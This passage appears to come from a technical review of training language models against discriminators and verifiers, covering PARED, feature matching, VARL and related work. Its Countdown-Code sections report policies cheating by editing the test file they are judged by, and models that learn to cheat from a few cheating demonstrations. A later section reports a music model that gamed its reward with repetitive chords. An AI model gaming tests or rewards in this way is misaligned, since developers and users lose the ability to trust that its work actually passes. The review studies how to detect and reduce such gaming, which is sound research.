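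The logistic discriminator takes a weighted sum of 44 quantities: the eight features, their squares and the 28 products of two different features. It can detect only differences in the averages of these quantities. When all the weights are zero, D is 0.5 for every response, and the slope of the training objective with respect to each weight is half the difference between that quantity's average over the demonstrations and its average over the samples. If all the averages match, every slope is zero, and because the objective is concave, no other weights can do better.

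Suppose half the demonstrations are 400 tokens long and half are 600. Three quarters of the policy's samples are 500 tokens long, and the rest are split evenly between 300 and 700. The demonstrations and the samples have the same average length and the same average squared length, so the discriminator can't use length to separate them, although no sample has the same length as any demonstration.

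To test whether the demonstrations added anything to Gemma's ratings, Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no discriminator. The table gives each policy's win rate against its original model, with GPT-5.1's responses as the demonstrations.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
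| Ratings only, from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, from the original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then ratings only | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

After SFT, maximising the ratings made the Qwen policy worse, while PARED improved it. Wiliński and colleagues take this as support for learning how the features characterise demonstrations instead of maximising the ratings. But PARED also had access to length and topic, which the ratings-only reward lacked. Length can't explain the gap, because PARED did almost as well without it, but topic might explain some of the gap.

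With Gemma, by contrast, maximising the ratings beat PARED by 14 percentage points when training started after SFT and by 17 when it started from the original model. Gemma had performed equally well before and after SFT, so it may have had little to gain from imitating GPT-5.1.

PARED did better in a test with DeepSeek-V3.2's demonstrations and a different set of prompts. The Qwen policy won 71.7 percent of comparisons when trained from the original model and 66.6 percent when trained after SFT, compared with 56.1 percent for SFT alone. PARED also helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 of GPT-5.1's responses instead of 4,000, SFT reached 57.9 percent and SFT followed by PARED reached 65.5 percent.

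The gains after SFT may not have come from matching the demonstrations. In all three settings, the policy's features ended up further from those of the demonstrations than they were after SFT, and for Qwen on the original prompts the measured distance roughly tripled. A judge can therefore prefer a policy that has moved away from the demonstrator, possibly because the reward still favours high helpfulness ratings. When training started from the original Qwen model instead, the distance fell by about 70 percent.

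### Matching features without training a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, need no discriminator at all. In their method, energy-based fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the language model serves as the feature map. The copy reads the prompt and a response, and its internal activations at three depths form a long list of numbers, φ. Training brings the average φ of the policy's samples closer to that of the demonstrations. The reward for a sample ŷ is

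2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·φ̄,

where y is the demonstration for the same prompt, φ̄ is the average of the policy's other samples, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A sample earns more for resembling the demonstration and less for resembling the policy's other samples, which discourages the policy from repeating one kind of answer.

This reward gives rare habits less weight than a density ratio does. Suppose there is one feature for each kind of advice about the wine stain, equal to 1 if the answer gives that advice and 0 otherwise. The average reward for an answer is then 2(p − q), twice the difference between how often demonstrators and the policy give that advice. Demonstrators recommend vinegar 3 percent of the time and the policy 0.1 percent, so an answer recommending it gets an average reward of only 0.058, whereas the log ratio was 3.4. But the experiments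 rescaled the features, which changes these weights.

Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming questions with reference solutions. It solved 54.8 percent of benchmark problems, compared with 48.3 percent after SFT and 53.5 percent after reinforcement learning with unit tests. On plain code from GitHub, which has no tests, their method reached 54.8 percent and SFT reached 50.4 percent. On translations by people, it beat both alternatives by a small margin. Although the policy generated only eight tokens at a time during training, its lead over the other policies in matching the demonstrations' features grew in longer completions.

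Despite these gains, the method may still rely on source cues. Nobody selected the activations for relevance, and they may encode a stock greeting as readily as a correct answer. Replacing the feature network with one that had random weights lowered performance only modestly.

### Naming what is irrelevant

Sometimes it is easier to specify what the discriminator should ignore. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, training simulated robot arms with 100 remote-controlled human demonstrations per task. They observed that as a robot improves, its behaviour no longer distinguishes it from the demonstrations, so the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant details.

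Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, before the person or the robot has done anything useful, so only irrelevant details can separate these frames by source. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on them reaches 50 percent or more, training reverses the loss for those frames, and the discriminator unlearns whatever details it was using. Developers don't have to list those details. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same constraint to recorded data.

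In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. An ordinary discriminator memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations, and it classified new demonstrations as the robot's work. The robot trained against it earned about 30 points out of 200, compared with about 180 with the constraint. Without the extra blocks, both versions scored around 160. The constraint also needed random distortion of the camera images. When Żołna and colleagues removed the distortion, the constrained robot's score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

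For text, a developer could build a similar set from questions so easy that the demonstrators and the policy always answer them correctly. A discriminator that could still tell the demonstrators' answers from the policy's would be using style.

### Leaving correctness to a verifier

Animators used a task reward and a separate discriminator before language model researchers did. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, uses a hand-written reward for what the character should do, such as reaching a target. A discriminator trained on motion clips from actors or animators scores how the character moves. It receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet, but no information about the task. The total reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

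In VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), Damani and colleagues compute the reward by multiplying the discriminator's score by a verifier's result, which is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The discriminator's score therefore counts only for responses that pass. The discriminator also trains only on passing responses, because its scores for the others don't affect the reward.

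Suppose the verifier in the stock-phrase example is perfect and the discriminator's only input is whether the phrase is present. The phrase appears in 60 percent of correct samples and 5 percent of demonstrations. A correct answer without the phrase earns 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or 0.70. A correct answer with it earns 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or 0.08, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Correct answers now always score higher than wrong ones, even if the demonstrator is less accurate than the policy. But a policy that used the phrase in every answer would gain at most 0.08 by being correct, so a discriminator that detects the policy's style too well can leave the verifier with little effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues pause updates to their discriminator while its accuracy on recent samples is above 80 percent.

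They tested VARL on three tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Demonstrations | Verifier | What the discriminator reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 22,000 | Human fixes | Unit tests | The problem, the faulty program and the fix |
| Stories | 25,000 | Human stories from Reddit | An AI judge that compares the story with a human one | A summary of the story |
| Countdown-Code | 15,000 | Solutions by o4-mini | The test file the policy returns | The two returned files |

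In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as training with the unit tests alone did. The policy trained only on unit tests usually rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to in its prompt. The policy trained with VARL made edits close in size to those of human programmers. Training with the discriminator alone had led to small edits but no improvement in accuracy, so the gain in correctness must have come from the tests.

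For stories, the "verifier" during training was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's opinion of how each story compared with a human one. GPT-5.5 judged the final policies. Training on Gemini's opinion alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL's 22 percent, but about 30 percent of the stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other policies. A stronger KL penalty made the stories somewhat more like human ones, but it also reduced the win rate and never brought them as close as VARL did.

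### Whole stories and summaries

Damani and colleagues also trained a version of VARL in which the discriminator read the whole story instead of a summary. This discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. The AI judge gave them lower rewards than it gave stories from the summary version, which also trained more steadily. Refitting alone therefore didn't stop length from dominating the reward, even though it had prevented runaway growth in PARED.

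Gemini wrote the summaries, describing each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. This removes most information about length, but other clues to the story's source may remain. Sun and colleagues could still identify which model had written a response after another model had paraphrased it. A policy might also learn to write stories that Gemini summarises favourably, whether or not readers would like them.

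### Demonstrations that cheat

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues designed the third task, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, to measure cheating (*Countdown-Code*, 2026). Checking each answer against the original puzzle shows whether the policy solved it or cheated.

Even a few cheating demonstrations can teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent cheated, and then used reinforcement learning with the returned test as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then cheated in over 96 percent of its answers. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the Qwen model was not one of them.

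Damani and colleagues used a set of demonstrations in which 10 percent involved cheating. VARL raised the true accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20 percent after SFT to 60 percent, nearly matching the accuracy from training with a test file that the policy couldn't change. Only 1 percent of its answers involved cheating. Cheating became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that once the policy cheated often, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that the policy had written the answer.

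An exact density ratio would not have pushed cheating this low, because it rewards cheating until the policy cheats as often as the demonstrator. The store of old samples may explain the result. Half of each discriminator batch came from a random selection of all samples so far, including the cheating answers from around step 30, so cheating may have looked more typical of the policy than it was by then. The policy's cheating may also have looked different from o4-mini's. Either way, developers shouldn't count on a discriminator to remove a fault that its demonstrations contain.

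### Multiplying or adding the rewards

Multiplying the verifier's result by D mattered on this task because cheating answers could pass the verifier. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheating answer a D of 0.05 and an honest but wrong answer 0.9. If the developer adds the verifier's result to D, the cheating answer scores 1.05 and the honest one 0.9. If the developer multiplies them, the scores are 0.05 and 0. Cheating still scores slightly higher than honest failure, but an honest correct answer with a D of 0.5 scores ten times as much as cheating. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, multiplying worked much better than adding on the puzzles, but the choice made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits and correct fixes don't conflict.

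Adding the discriminator's score to another reward can work when neither score is easy to satisfy alone. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony, the model repeated a few safe chords. They then added −ln(1 − D) from a discriminator trained on chords from real songs, which receives the chords but not the melody. In simulations, this restored variety without losing harmony, while an otherwise identical model without the discriminator stayed repetitive.

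Twelve experienced musicians then played with the system and rated it higher than an earlier harmony-trained system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The earlier system had also trained on less music and without a term that encourages varied output, so their ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect as cleanly as the simulations do.

### Does this bring back the judgement of quality?

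A developer who chooses features or writes a verifier is again judging responses, which demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary. Several of these experiments depend heavily on such judgements. PARED's helpfulness and harmlessness features are ratings of quality by a larger model, so it is misleading to describe its reward as coming from demonstrations alone, as Wiliński and colleagues do. For VARL's story summaries, Gemini is prompted to comment on how well structured, repetitive and original each story is.

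The usual reply is that naming a relevant property is easier than deciding how to score it. *AMP* makes this case for animation, where a reward for reaching a target is fairly simple to write but one for natural movement is exceptionally difficult. The same was true in bug fixing, where the feature map only removed the policy's reasoning before the discriminator read the fix. Nobody had to define how large an edit should be, because the human fixes supplied that information.

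PARED tests this more directly, because its ratings-only policies used the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores with fixed, equal weights. Learning the weights from demonstrations worked better for Qwen after SFT and worse for Gemma. So demonstrations can add useful information to a list of named properties, but developers can't assume they will.

If the developer forgets to name a property, the policy can't learn it from the discriminator, and if the developer names one that is easy to manipulate, such as length, the policy may exploit it. Damani and colleagues expect that developers will increasingly choose features by writing prompts for a language model that extracts them. This is less work than programming each feature, but the developer still has to know which properties to ask for and on which of them the demonstrators are better than the policy.
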